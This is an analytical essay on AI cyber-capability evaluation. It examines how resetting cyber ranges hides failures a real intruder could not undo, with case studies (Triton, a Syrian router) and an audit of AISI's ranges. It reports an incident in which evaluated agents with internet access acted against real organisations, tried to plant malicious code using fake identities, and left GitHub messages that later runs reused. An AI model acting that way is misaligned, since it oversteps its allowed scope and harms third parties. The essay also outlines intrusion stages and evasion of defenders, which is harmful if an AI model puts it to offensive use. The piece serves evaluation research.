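# Irreversible failures in real network intrusions and in resettable cyber ranges

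## What a cyber range is and what resetting it hides

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attack and defence. Most ranges exist to train people, but in the last few years evaluators have also used them to measure how well AI agents can hack. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without a person steering it. In each attempt, called a run, the evaluator gives the agent a starting position and a goal, such as a protected file or an administrator's account, and lets it work until it succeeds, fails or uses up its budget. The evaluator then resets the range, restoring all or part of it to an earlier state so that the effects of the agent's actions disappear.

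A live network, one that real people and organisations depend on, cannot be reset. An intruder who crashes a server there has to continue without it, and an administrator may check the logs to find out what happened. Some failures are irreversible, meaning that the intruder cannot undo their effects within the operation. For example, the intruder may lose access, or the defenders may discover the intrusion. Resetting a range undoes many failures that would be irreversible on a live network, but it is not obvious how much this distorts the scores.

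### One intrusion, from foothold to control

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack on a company's network into seven stages. In an office network of about twenty machines, they run roughly like this. The intruder looks over what the company exposes to the internet (reconnaissance) and finds an old web application with a known flaw. It exploits the flaw to run commands on one server (initial access), then arranges to keep that access, which gives it a foothold (a machine or account inside the network that it controls). From there it searches for passwords (credential access), gains administrator's rights (privilege escalation), and uses both to reach neighbouring machines (lateral movement). It has reached its objective when it controls the domain, the central directory that controls who may log in to what. In practice the middle stages repeat for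 each new machine.

Cyber range tests often start partway through an intrusion. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assumed the intruder already had initial access, because there are many ways to get it and the interesting part is what an agent does next.

An agent can fail at any of these stages, and usually it tries again. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges for *AgentCyberRange*, with 156 internal machines, of which 113 were decoys. The agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness to find. Against one server, the model GPT-5.5 failed with a ready-made exploit in one run, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took control of the machine. When antivirus software deleted a malicious page that an agent had planted on a web server, the agent changed the page and soon regained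 its foothold. Recovery, which means continuing towards the goal after a failure by retrying, repairing or changing route, is part of hacking skill. But the agents also kept setting off honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract intruders, and they left warnings in the logs. Those warnings have no consequences for an agent unless the range has a defender to read them.

A company of any size has two layers of defence that monitor for intrusions. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the machine. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reads the alerts and decides how to respond, including by containment, or cutting off a machine or account that the team believes the intruder controls. A range can have the software without the team. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber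 range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had protective software running on its machines but no SOC, and that neither people nor AI agents responded to incidents. The software could block an action, but nobody would then investigate what the action meant.

### How evaluators build a range and put it back

AISI runs its ranges on large physical servers, each with a hypervisor, a program that lets one computer host many virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The network between the virtual machines is also software, so the builders can add firewalls and divide it into segments. Ghanem said the institute rejected containers, the lighter packages in which most simple hacking tests run, because they work poorly with Windows machines and realistic monitoring.

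A virtual machine is a set of files on its host, so the host can save the machine's exact state at a chosen moment as a snapshot. Restoring the snapshot erases every later change, including planted files, changed passwords, crashed services, locked accounts and log entries. Some evaluators instead build a new copy of the range for each run, which has the same effect. Liu and colleagues' toolchain does this, giving each trial its own isolated set of targets and cleaning up when the trial ends.

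Evaluators have good reasons to reset a range between runs. The same model with the same instructions may take over a machine in one run and fail to in the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. *The Last Ones*, an earlier AISI range, simulates a corporate attack in 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from five independent runs on it, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Each of those runs has to start from the same state. Resetting also keeps comparisons between models fair, because otherwise a second model could find passwords that the first had stolen and get credit for the first model's work. Evaluators also have many runs to complete, and AISI did 122 for one exercise in July 2026, with seven models on two ranges.

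That exercise is also the best argument for keeping ranges closed. AISI had given the agents open internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by creating fake identities to vouch for it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. An evaluator who wants more realistic consequences therefore has to build them into the range, rather than simply let agents act on live networks.

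### Why capture-the-flag tasks avoid the problem

Before ranges, evaluators relied mostly on capture-the-flag tasks, which they still use. In these tasks, an agent connects to a vulnerable server and must return a string of text hidden there, called the flag. A computer can grade the answer by comparing two strings, and public tasks often have records of how long human players took.

According to Ghanem, the typical puzzle is a handful of Linux containers on a flat network, where each one can see all the others. It has few false leads and rarely any defensive monitoring, and solutions to the public puzzles are usually online. The security company Irregular, introducing its own multi-stage benchmark in *CyScenarioBench*, added that short tasks end before errors can accumulate or an attacker's plan can lead to a dead end.

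Proof of success in a range can look much like a puzzle's flag. In Zero Energy, the agent had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. Liu and colleagues' software checked for a marker on each captured machine. But a range has more steps between the start and that proof, so an agent can break something on one machine that it later needs on another. If an agent crashes a puzzle with one server, the evaluator restarts it and little is lost, because nothing else depended on it. The same restart in the middle of a 32-step attack gives the agent a second chance that it might not have had on a live network.

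### Three resets that are easy to confuse

Restoring the whole range between runs is the most visible reset and probably the least harmful. It erases the agent's gains along with the damage, and each run normally starts with a fresh agent that remembers nothing, so the average over many runs is a fair estimate of what one attempt achieves in that range. Reporting the best of several runs as if it were one attempt is misleading, because a real intruder can't retry on an untouched copy of the same company. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the internal-network tasks set by Liu and colleagues on average, but 43.9% when a success in any of three attempts counted.

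This reset also restores only the systems inside the range. During the AISI incident, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, which AISI could not reset. The messages explained how to reuse accounts the agent had created there. Agents in later runs found the messages and used the accounts.

Repair during a run differs from a reset because the agent keeps its gains. A script restarts a crashed service. Account lockouts, which block an account after a set number of failed logins, expire after a few minutes, or the builders never enabled them. Live networks also repair themselves, so a range with no repair would make failures too permanent. The length of the repair matters, as does whether anyone investigates why the service went down. A restart can also hurt the intruder. Liu and colleagues had some machines reboot periodically, and an agent lost its access if it had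 not set that access up to survive a reboot.

Resetting a range can also erase what its defenders have learned. Suppose a SOC cleans an infected laptop and returns it to its owner. The laptop is restored, but the staff still know which account the intruder used and what its tools look like, so they will be quicker next time. In a static range, no defender reacts to the agent, so there is no such knowledge to lose. In a defended range, people, software or AI agents respond during the attack and can build up knowledge, but it is lost when the run ends. In selected ranges, Liu and colleagues had an AI agent play the defender and react to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. Each trial gets its own copy of the range, so that defender presumably starts each trial with no knowledge of earlier intruders.

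An evaluator can choose these settings separately. Nothing stops a range from restoring its machines overnight and keeping the defender's notes.

### Does free failure make persistence look like skill?

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past one stage of an attack on a single try. With ten independent tries and no penalty for failure, its chance rises to about 65%, though it is no better at hacking. If a range allows this many tries at every stage, its score reflects persistence as well as skill, and persistence helps very little on a network where the SOC responds to the third failed try. By this argument, ranges overstate what agents can do.

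When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The model's progress was still rising when it hit the 100-million-token limit, but the curve alone cannot show whether this came from retrying without consequences or from longer and more careful work. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* are perhaps more telling. The model averaged 100% on individual challenges in network attack but only 52% on those in evasion, where its predecessor had scored 51%. Getting in and going unnoticed seem to be separate abilities, and a range without defenders mainly tests the first.

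Tests with human attackers can have resets too. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described two exercises in which its red team, authorised specialists who play the attacker, used comparable methods against two organisations at the same time. At a water and wastewater operator, staff took the infected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). This forced the red team to switch to an "assume breach" exercise, which continues from a foothold the organisers grant. Real intruders would have had to find another way in.

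However, a range that ignores noise is close to the truth for some defenders. At the other organisation, a government services body, the SOC was receiving thousands of false alarms. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that staff looked at some alerts the red team had caused, could not work out whose system was involved, and marked them as false positives. The red team read the SOC's email to see whether anyone had noticed, and nobody had. CISA (2023) also reported on an organisation with mature security that missed a red team for the whole assessment, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Despite the water operator's speed, the red team still gained full control of the domain there, though only after the restart.

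A range may also understate the danger because real attackers have more time and more targets. In the 2023 case, the red team had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but could not complete it before the assessment period ended. Liu and colleagues stopped their agents after 500 steps or two hours. An actual intruder can wait for months, which is why CISA has a type of assessment, SILENTSHIELD, that starts with a long, unannounced simulated intrusion and measures how long an attacker could stay inside. An intruder shut out of one company can also move on to the next, whereas a range score covers a single target.

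I would not lean too hard on the CISA cases, though.

Red-team members are skilled and try to stay quiet, so defenders who miss them may still catch a careless agent that triggers every honeypot. A handful of published assessments is also not enough to estimate how often SOCs fail in general.

### Who relies on the scores

AI companies have written frameworks setting out how they intend to manage severe risks from their models, and the industry body Frontier Model Forum counts cyberattack among those risks. Companies use test results when making decisions under these frameworks. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its framework in September 2026 and delayed public access. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to justify launching an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important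 software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records that some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

Governments use the scores too. Ghanem named regulation and large policy decisions among the purposes of AISI's ranges. In December 2026 AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had beaten the range in every completed run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If scores like these are too high, companies hold back useful models and defenders prepare for the wrong attacker. A company may also release a model with safeguards too weak for what it can do because its score was too low.

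## Listing the failures an intruder cannot undo

To find out what a reset hides, an evaluator needs a list of the failures that would have lasted on a live network. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, already have a rough one. Many of them use Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack programs called modules. Before running a module against a client's payroll server, a tester wants to know whether it might take the server down, so Metasploit requires the author of each new module to declare what damage it may do, what traces it leaves and how reliably it works.

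The stability labels cover the damage a module may do. One marks modules that are safe. Others mark modules that may crash a service (a background program that answers requests, such as a web server or database) or the whole operating system, with separate labels for whether the service or machine restarts or stays down. Two more mark modules that make some resource unavailable. The side-effect labels cover files left on the disk, changed settings, signs of compromise in the logs, account lockouts, and rarer effects such as a message on the screen or a noise from the speakers. The reliability labels separate modules that should work every time from those that may fail at first, those that may work only once, and those that have to wait for an event such as a restart.

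Testers have to answer to a client for what they break, so their labels for exploits suit an evaluator fairly well. But the labels are crude, because each marks what may happen without giving a probability, and none covers how long a service stays down or who investigates. Exploits that an AI agent writes itself also have no labels.

### Crashed services

Many exploits work by corrupting memory. A running program keeps its data in memory close to addresses that determine which instruction it executes next. If the program accepts more input than it has room for, the excess can overwrite one of those addresses, and an intruder can use carefully chosen input to redirect the program to other instructions. The correct address depends on the exact version of the program and on how the operating system has arranged memory, which modern systems deliberately vary. If the address is wrong, the program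 usually tries to execute something that is not a valid instruction, and the operating system stops the program.

If the flaw is in an ordinary service, only that service crashes, but a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, may cause the whole machine to halt or reboot.

Rapid7 (2012), the company behind Metasploit, warned that an exploit can destabilise a system it was not designed for, that some exploits work on the first try but not the second, and that others succeed but leave the system unstable. An agent's earlier tries against a service may therefore change the target, so its fifth try may not have the same odds of success as its first.

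How long the service stays down depends on how the administrators set up the server. Many servers run a supervisor, a program that restarts a failed service within seconds, often with a limit on consecutive restarts. Without a supervisor, or once the supervisor reaches its limit, the service stays down until a person repairs it. A reboot takes minutes and erases whatever the intruder kept only in memory.

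After a successful memory-corruption exploit, the intruder's instructions run inside the hijacked program, so if that program later crashes, the intruder loses both the service and the access gained through it. If the intruder was using that machine to pass traffic to other machines deeper in the network, contact with those is lost too.

A service that crashes and restarts on its own leaves a log entry that an administrator may never read. If the service stays down, users complain or monitoring software reports it, and somebody has to find out why. Administrators tend to suspect a fault before an attack, because most crashes are faults. This can keep the intruder from being discovered, but the intruder may still lose access if an administrator installs an update to stop the crashes and unknowingly fixes the flaw being exploited.

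### Locked accounts

Windows controls account lockout with three settings. The threshold is the number of failed logins that locks the account. It can be set from 1 to 999, and 0 turns lockout off, according to Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold*. The counting window is how long after a failed login the count returns to zero. It cannot be longer than the lockout itself, according to Microsoft's *Reset account lockout counter after*. The duration is how long the account stays locked. According to Microsoft's *Account lockout duration*, it can be set from 1 to 99,999 minutes (about 69 days), and 0 keeps the account locked until an administrator unlocks it. A 0 in a range's configuration is easy to misread because it is the most lenient value for the threshold but the strictest for the duration.

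Microsoft recommends 10/10/10 as a baseline: ten failures within ten minutes lock the account for ten minutes.

Suppose an agent guesses passwords for a single account, and the 137th is correct. In a range without lockout, it logs in after perhaps a minute, and the evaluator records a stolen account. Under the baseline, the tenth failure locks the account, and Windows refuses every login for ten minutes, even with the right password. An agent that doesn't read the error messages will try the correct password, be refused and cross it off. An agent that waits for each lockout to end will do so 13 times, which adds 130 minutes, more than the two hours Liu and colleagues allowed for a whole run.

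Other documented settings lead to other results.

| Setting | Effect of the tenth failure | What happens to guess 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | None | It works |
| 10/10/10 baseline | Ten-minute lock | It works after 130 minutes of waiting |
| Threshold 10, duration 0 | Lock until an administrator acts | The agent cannot make it without an administrator's help |
| Microsoft cloud account, default settings | One-minute lock, then another after every further failure | It comes after more than two hours of waiting |
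| Limit of 100 consecutive failures | None | The service disabled the password 37 guesses earlier |

The cloud setting is the default in Microsoft's online login service, which locks an account after ten failures, or after three for US government customers. Lockouts get longer as failures continue, at a rate Microsoft does not disclose. The service also counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so the account's owner can often keep working while a stranger is locked out. The limit of 100 comes from *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, published by NIST, the US standards institute. Agencies may choose a lower limit. A service using this limit disables the password after the hundredth failure, and the owner has to go through a registration process before logging in with a password again.

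The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because a threshold of 0 is the default for a Windows domain. A range builder who leaves lockout off may simply have copied a real company. Microsoft considers 0 a reasonable choice for organisations that require complex passwords and have robust alerts for a series of failed logins, because with lockout on, anyone with access to the network could lock out the entire staff by repeatedly entering wrong passwords for every account. In an organisation that followed this advice, guess 137 would still work, but the 136 failures before it would already have triggered an alert.

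The built-in Administrator account on each Windows machine used to be an exception because Windows could not lock it. In October 2022, Microsoft added a way to lock the account and turned it on by default for new computers, but it affects only network logins.

Counting the guesses in a run's log can mislead in two ways. The login protocol Kerberos sometimes retries by itself, and each retry counts towards the threshold, so a real account could lock before the agent's tenth guess. Lockout also has no effect on offline guessing. An intruder who has copied a file of scrambled passwords can test any number of guesses against it on another computer without locking an account, so thousands of guesses are realistic in that case.

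A lockout is also visible. The account's owner can't log in and calls the help desk, or a program that uses the account stops working. Security software may detect the lockout too. Elastic's ready-made detection rule for Microsoft's cloud login service, *Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected*, runs every 15 minutes, searches the previous half hour, and raises a high-severity alert if it finds many failed logins to locked accounts.

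### From an alert to eviction

An alert by itself does the intruder no harm. An analyst in the SOC then triages it, identifying the machine and account involved and looking for an innocent explanation. Many alerts are closed at this stage, like those that staff marked as false positives in one of the CISA exercises.

If the analyst suspects an intruder, defenders usually contain the affected machine or account, and the intruder loses access to it, sometimes within minutes. Then they search the rest of the network for the same file, outside address or stolen account. The intruder can therefore lose machines where it made no mistake because of one noisy mistake elsewhere. Password changes make every stolen password worthless, including those the intruder was saving for later. Eviction means removing the intruder from every machine and closing the way it got in. Defenders often delay eviction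 until they think they have found every foothold, since a partial clean-up warns the intruder and leaves it somewhere to return from.

The delay between a mistake and its consequences complicates measurement. An agent may set off an alert with a careless scan at step 40 and lose its foothold at step 300, while doing something quite different. A short run might end before the loss occurs. A range that applies a fixed penalty at the moment of each mistake therefore gets the timing wrong, even if the penalty matches the average harm. Successful actions can set off alerts too, and Metasploit's side-effect labels apply to a module whether or not it achieves its purpose.

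### The Triton attack on a petrochemical plant

In 2017, faulty malware exposed the intruders who had installed it at a Saudi petrochemical plant. E&E News identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. The intruders wanted control of its safety instrumented system, the controllers that shut the plant down automatically when conditions become dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group had been on the plant's corporate network for at least a year before it reached the safety system. There it installed the malware, later named Triton, which altered the controllers' software in memory and could have stopped them from protecting the plant.

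In June 2017 one of the controllers shut down part of the plant for no clear reason. Specialists from its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, ran tests on site, took the controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted, and the intruders kept their access.

On August 4 the safety system shut down part of the plant again. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in Triton had caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. This time the engineers looked further and found strange traffic between the office network and the workstations that ran the plant. A team from the oil company Saudi Aramco then found Triton's files. The plant was down for more than a week. The security company FireEye, which Security Affairs quotes, judged with moderate confidence that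 the intruders had not meant to cause the shutdown.

The intruders kept some of their access after they were discovered. According to E&E News, they deleted Triton from the workstations once they realised that the plant had noticed them. The plant's security team changed passwords and added a second login step, but the intruders still controlled enough of the corporate network to intercept the login codes. Saudi Aramco's specialists could not get them out, so the plant hired FireEye. The FBI adds that after the August shutdown the intruders got back into a file server to read about the plant's response. They still had footholds by then, but they had already failed at their main purpose.

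Schneider Electric designs safety controllers to stop the plant when something looks wrong, so this result is not typical of buggy malware. The same sort of bug on an office server might only have crashed a service. The June shutdown is probably the more useful example for someone building a range. The intruders made a serious, very visible mistake and experts examined the equipment, yet the intruders faced no consequences for about two months. Jeffries and colleagues blame the plant's main support provider for not recognising the first failures as a security problem, and note that the owners called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

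### Burned exploits and servers

A failure can also deprive an intruder of something needed for other operations, such as an exploit. Practitioners call an exploit burned when defenders have captured it and can recognise it or repair the flaw it uses.

Triton relied on a flaw in the controllers that nobody outside the group knew about. Schneider Electric disclosed the flaw in late 2017 and released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, about ten months after the August shutdown. The exploit remained useful even then because some plants were still using the older version, as the FBI warned in 2022. Exposing an exploit reduces the number of targets it works on, but this can take years in industries that replace equipment slowly.

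The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide* describes an indictment that accuses a Russian programmer and unnamed co-conspirators of the attack. The indictment alleges that between February and July 2018 they also researched similar refineries in the United States and tried to hack the company that owned them. They failed, but there is no sign that the burned exploit was the reason, since they apparently never got far enough to need it.

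Intruders can lose infrastructure in the same way. They control their malware from outside servers, and defenders who find a server's address can block it and share it with other organisations. In October 2018 FireEye linked Triton to a Moscow research institute, partly through an internet address. An analyst at the security company Symantec told E&E News that publishing such details makes a group abandon the infrastructure, which leaves investigators with nothing to watch. A rented server is much easier to replace than an exploit for a safety controller, so a range should penalise losing the server less.

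Resetting a range between runs hides all of this, because the next run starts with the same exploit against the same unrepaired flaw. A real intruder who uses one exploit against fifty companies may lose it at all fifty when one of them captures it. That loss matters less the faster the intruder can make another exploit. If agents can regularly write their own, as GPT-5.5 once did for Liu and colleagues, losing one will matter less than it did for the Triton group.

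### An allegation about a Syrian router

Triton's operators were discovered while they still had access. Edward Snowden has alleged that American hackers in Syria in 2012 lost their access without being discovered.

Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the magazine Wired that an intelligence officer had described a failed NSA hack in Syria to him, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2014) in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*. According to the officer, NSA hackers tried to remotely install an exploit on a core router, a device that directs traffic between networks, at a major Syrian internet provider. The exploit would have given them access to email and other traffic from much of the country. Instead, the router stopped working entirely and Syria lost its connection to the internet. Volz (2014), in *Snowden Says the NSA Shut Down Syria's Internet*, writes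 that the outage lasted for days.

The hackers supposedly rushed to repair the router before the Syrians could find their software, but the dead router could not accept commands. Luckily for them, the Syrians seemed to care more about restoring the connection than about what had broken it. By this account, the NSA lost its access, but nobody discovered the attempt.

The allegation is second-hand, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. A press report archived in News Sniffer's *Snowden* quotes the internet company Cloudflare, which studied the outage when it happened and concluded that the cause was probably a change in the routers' configuration, not a physical failure or a cut cable. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested a version that would fit both accounts, in which the hackers accidentally broke their own connection to the router and people retelling the story described the unreachable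 router as dead. Another commenter doubted that one router's failure could disconnect a whole country.

We can't tell from the story how often such accidents happen, but both versions are technically plausible. Both involve a loss of access that is easy to overlook in a range. Intruders who attack a device that carries their own traffic can cut themselves off and then be unable to repair the damage or remove what they left behind.

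### A scale of severity

The losses in these examples fall into four levels. The first is a delay, after which the intruder can take the same action again. The second is a lost route, which closes one way forward but leaves the intruder in control of everything it already had. The third is a lost foothold, where the intruder no longer controls a particular machine or account. The fourth is a lost operation, where the intruder can no longer reach its goal, whatever else it still holds. The same failure can lead to a loss at any of these levels.

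| Failure | Delay | Lost route | Lost foothold | Lost operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed service | A supervisor restarts it | It stays down, but there are other ways forward | The intruder's access was running inside it | It was the only way to the goal |
| Locked account | It unlocks after ten minutes | An administrator has to unlock it | The intruder's access depended on it | The lockout starts an investigation that ends in eviction |
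| Alert | The intruder has to wait while staff check a server | The SOC blocks a connection between two parts of the network | The SOC isolates a machine | The SOC finds every foothold |

Most failures are less serious for an intruder with spare footholds. Crashing a machine could end the intrusion if it is the only one the intruder can access, but an intruder with access to nine others can continue from those.

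Severity also depends on how much time is left. A ten-minute lockout only delays an intruder who has months, but it permanently closes the route for an agent with five minutes left in its run. A failure can therefore be more severe in a range than on a live network. The effect of an investigation is harder to predict. The two Triton shutdowns had the same kind of cause, yet the one in June did the intruders little or no harm and the one in August ended their operation, mainly because people asked different questions afterwards. An evaluator who gives every crash the same severity would be wrong about at least one of them.

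An intruder can also skip levels or reach them out of order. Triton's operators lost the operation before they lost all their footholds. In Snowden's account, the hackers went straight from a failed installation to a lost operation, if the router was the only one that could give them the traffic they wanted. Burned exploits and servers don't fit on the scale unless the intruder needs them again in the same operation, so an evaluator who cares about repeated attacks has to record them separately.

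## Checking which failures a range forgives

Two ranges can produce the same score even though one keeps accounts locked for the whole run and the other has no lockout. A reader can tell them apart by asking five questions about each type of failure.

1. Can it happen in this range?
2. Does its effect last until the end of the run?
3. Does its effect last into the next run?
4. Does it lower the score?
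5. Does the agent know about it?

Account lockout, for example, can happen only if the builders set a threshold above 0. Whether a lock lasts until the end of the run depends on the lockout duration and the length of the run, so a reader needs both numbers. The lock should not carry over into the next run if the evaluator resets the range. It lowers the score directly if the evaluator deducts points for each locked account, and indirectly if the agent needed that account to reach the goal. The agent may learn about lockout from its instructions or from an error message.

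Indirect penalties are easy to miss. A range with no explicit penalty for crashing a server can still be as harsh as a live network if the server stays down and the only route to the goal goes through it. A range forgives a failure only when the failure doesn't directly lower the score and its effect either wears off or never mattered.

How to interpret an agent's behaviour depends on what the agent knows. If its instructions mention only the goal, trying 500 passwords on one account may be a sensible strategy, and the log then provides little evidence of how the same agent would act if told to stay unnoticed. Agents also miss damage they cause, and Irregular found that models that handle individual tasks well often fail to resolve errors their own actions produced. Clear error messages in a range make such errors easier to repair than they might be on a live network.

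Effects that last into the next run are usually accidents, like the GitHub messages that AISI's agents left for later ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. A leftover foothold would raise the second model's score, while a service that was still down would lower it. Evaluators can look for such effects by putting the runs in the order they happened. If the same model does steadily better in later runs, the reset is probably incomplete.

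### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, are a good place to start because AISI has been open about what they lack. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery, but the agent also has to get through sections made up of ordinary office systems.

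The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never finished; 16 steps on average | Not stated in the posts |
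| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Later in 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 runs | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Later in 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 runs | Not stated in the posts |

With only ten runs, a rise from three completions to six could be luck, though luck is less likely because the newer version of Mythos Preview also improved on Cooling Tower.

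AISI stated in April that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, which is enough to show that they forgave triggered alerts. The ranges also lacked defensive tooling, so security software probably could not block an agent either.

Neither post mentions whether the ranges had account lockout or whether a crashed service came back, and the averages give only a hint. Mythos Preview's ten runs in April averaged 22 steps, and three of them reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Some of those seven may have run out of tokens, since the model was still making progress at the limit. But the average can't distinguish an agent that crashed the only server on its route from one that never found the server.

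Physical shutdowns are another failure to check for in Cooling Tower. Triton's operators were exposed when a safety system stopped part of the plant, and a wrong command to a controller could expose an AI agent in the same way. Mythos Preview's April runs don't help answer this because it got stuck in the office sections. AISI pointed out that this result doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished three runs, but the posts don't say whether a mistake in those runs could have stopped the simulated plant, or whether the plant would have stayed stopped.

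### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for the agent to find.

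The network has three Active Directory forests (separate groups of Windows domains) for corporate, management and research systems. The protections Zorz lists include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. The agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It had a network connection but no account in any of the domains.

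GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The five hours in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time, and cost an estimated $50.

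Zero Energy forgives somewhat less than the two older ranges because an agent had to find another way if the endpoint protection stopped its program. But the range had no SOC, so a blocked program never led to a search for the intruder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

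This gap matters more because the runs are long, which gives defenders far more time to notice the agent. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 924 minutes, or about 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed almost three times as long. In the CISA exercise at the water operator, staff took each infected machine off the network within 20 minutes.

Failures that only cause delay, by contrast, matter less in long runs. The 130 minutes of waiting before guess 137 under Microsoft's baseline would take up only about 14% of GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. Even if Zero Energy had lockout switched on, a ten-minute lock would barely have affected the result, though a lock that only an administrator could remove might have affected it more.

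AISI also misconfigured a router in a way that helped the agents. An agent could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. It could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that check logins, without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. AISI says the models effectively started from assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold in the network, though they still had no passwords.

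The router let agents skip the outward-facing machines, which removed from the audit's list failures such as crashing one of those machines or losing the only way in when an administrator repairs the flaw the agent used. This doesn't make Zero Energy easier than The Last Ones, which grants initial access on purpose, but the 12 of 12 result applies to an intruder who is already partly inside. According to Thesis9, the next version will test an outside start and an existing foothold separately.

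Two other settings made the agents' work easier. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of the machine, because the virtualisation it relies on did not work well inside virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which left the agents less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a better set-up might improve them. They are a floor for what the models can do in this range, but not for a network with a SOC, which AISI did not test.

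### The audit as a table

The table below applies the five questions to all three ranges. Question marks show points to look up in AISI's technical papers, which are more detailed than its blog posts.

| Failure | Range | Can it happen? | Lasts through the run? | Lasts into the next run? | Lowers the score? | Does the agent know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed service | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | Probably | ? | Probably not | Only if it costs a step | ? |
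| Crashed service | Zero Energy | Probably | ? | Probably not | Only if it blocks the goal | No warning beforehand |
| Locked account | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | ? | ? | Probably not | Only if it costs a step | ? |
| Locked account | Zero Energy | ? | ? | Probably not | Only if it blocks the goal | No warning beforehand |
| Block by security software | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | Probably not | – | – | – | – |
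| Block by security software | Zero Energy | Yes | ? | Probably not | Only if it blocks the goal | No warning beforehand |
| Investigation and eviction | All three | No | – | – | – | – |

Several of these answers are inferences. Crashes are probably possible because AISI uses full virtual machines running ordinary operating systems, and ordinary software can crash. The scoring column is based on the results AISI reports, which are steps completed for The Last Ones and success or failure for Zero Energy. "No warning beforehand" is based on Zorz's account that the agents received only the objective, though they may still have learned about a block or a lockout from an error message.

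The test dates support the answer about the next run. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours do not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once, presumably on separate copies of the range. Damage in one copy would then not have reached the others.

The bottom row matters most for interpreting the headline results, because an agent could not lose its foothold through a human decision in any of the three ranges. The rows for crashes and lockouts are harder to use. It may be wrong to assume that AISI's ranges forgive these failures, or that a "hardened" range does not.

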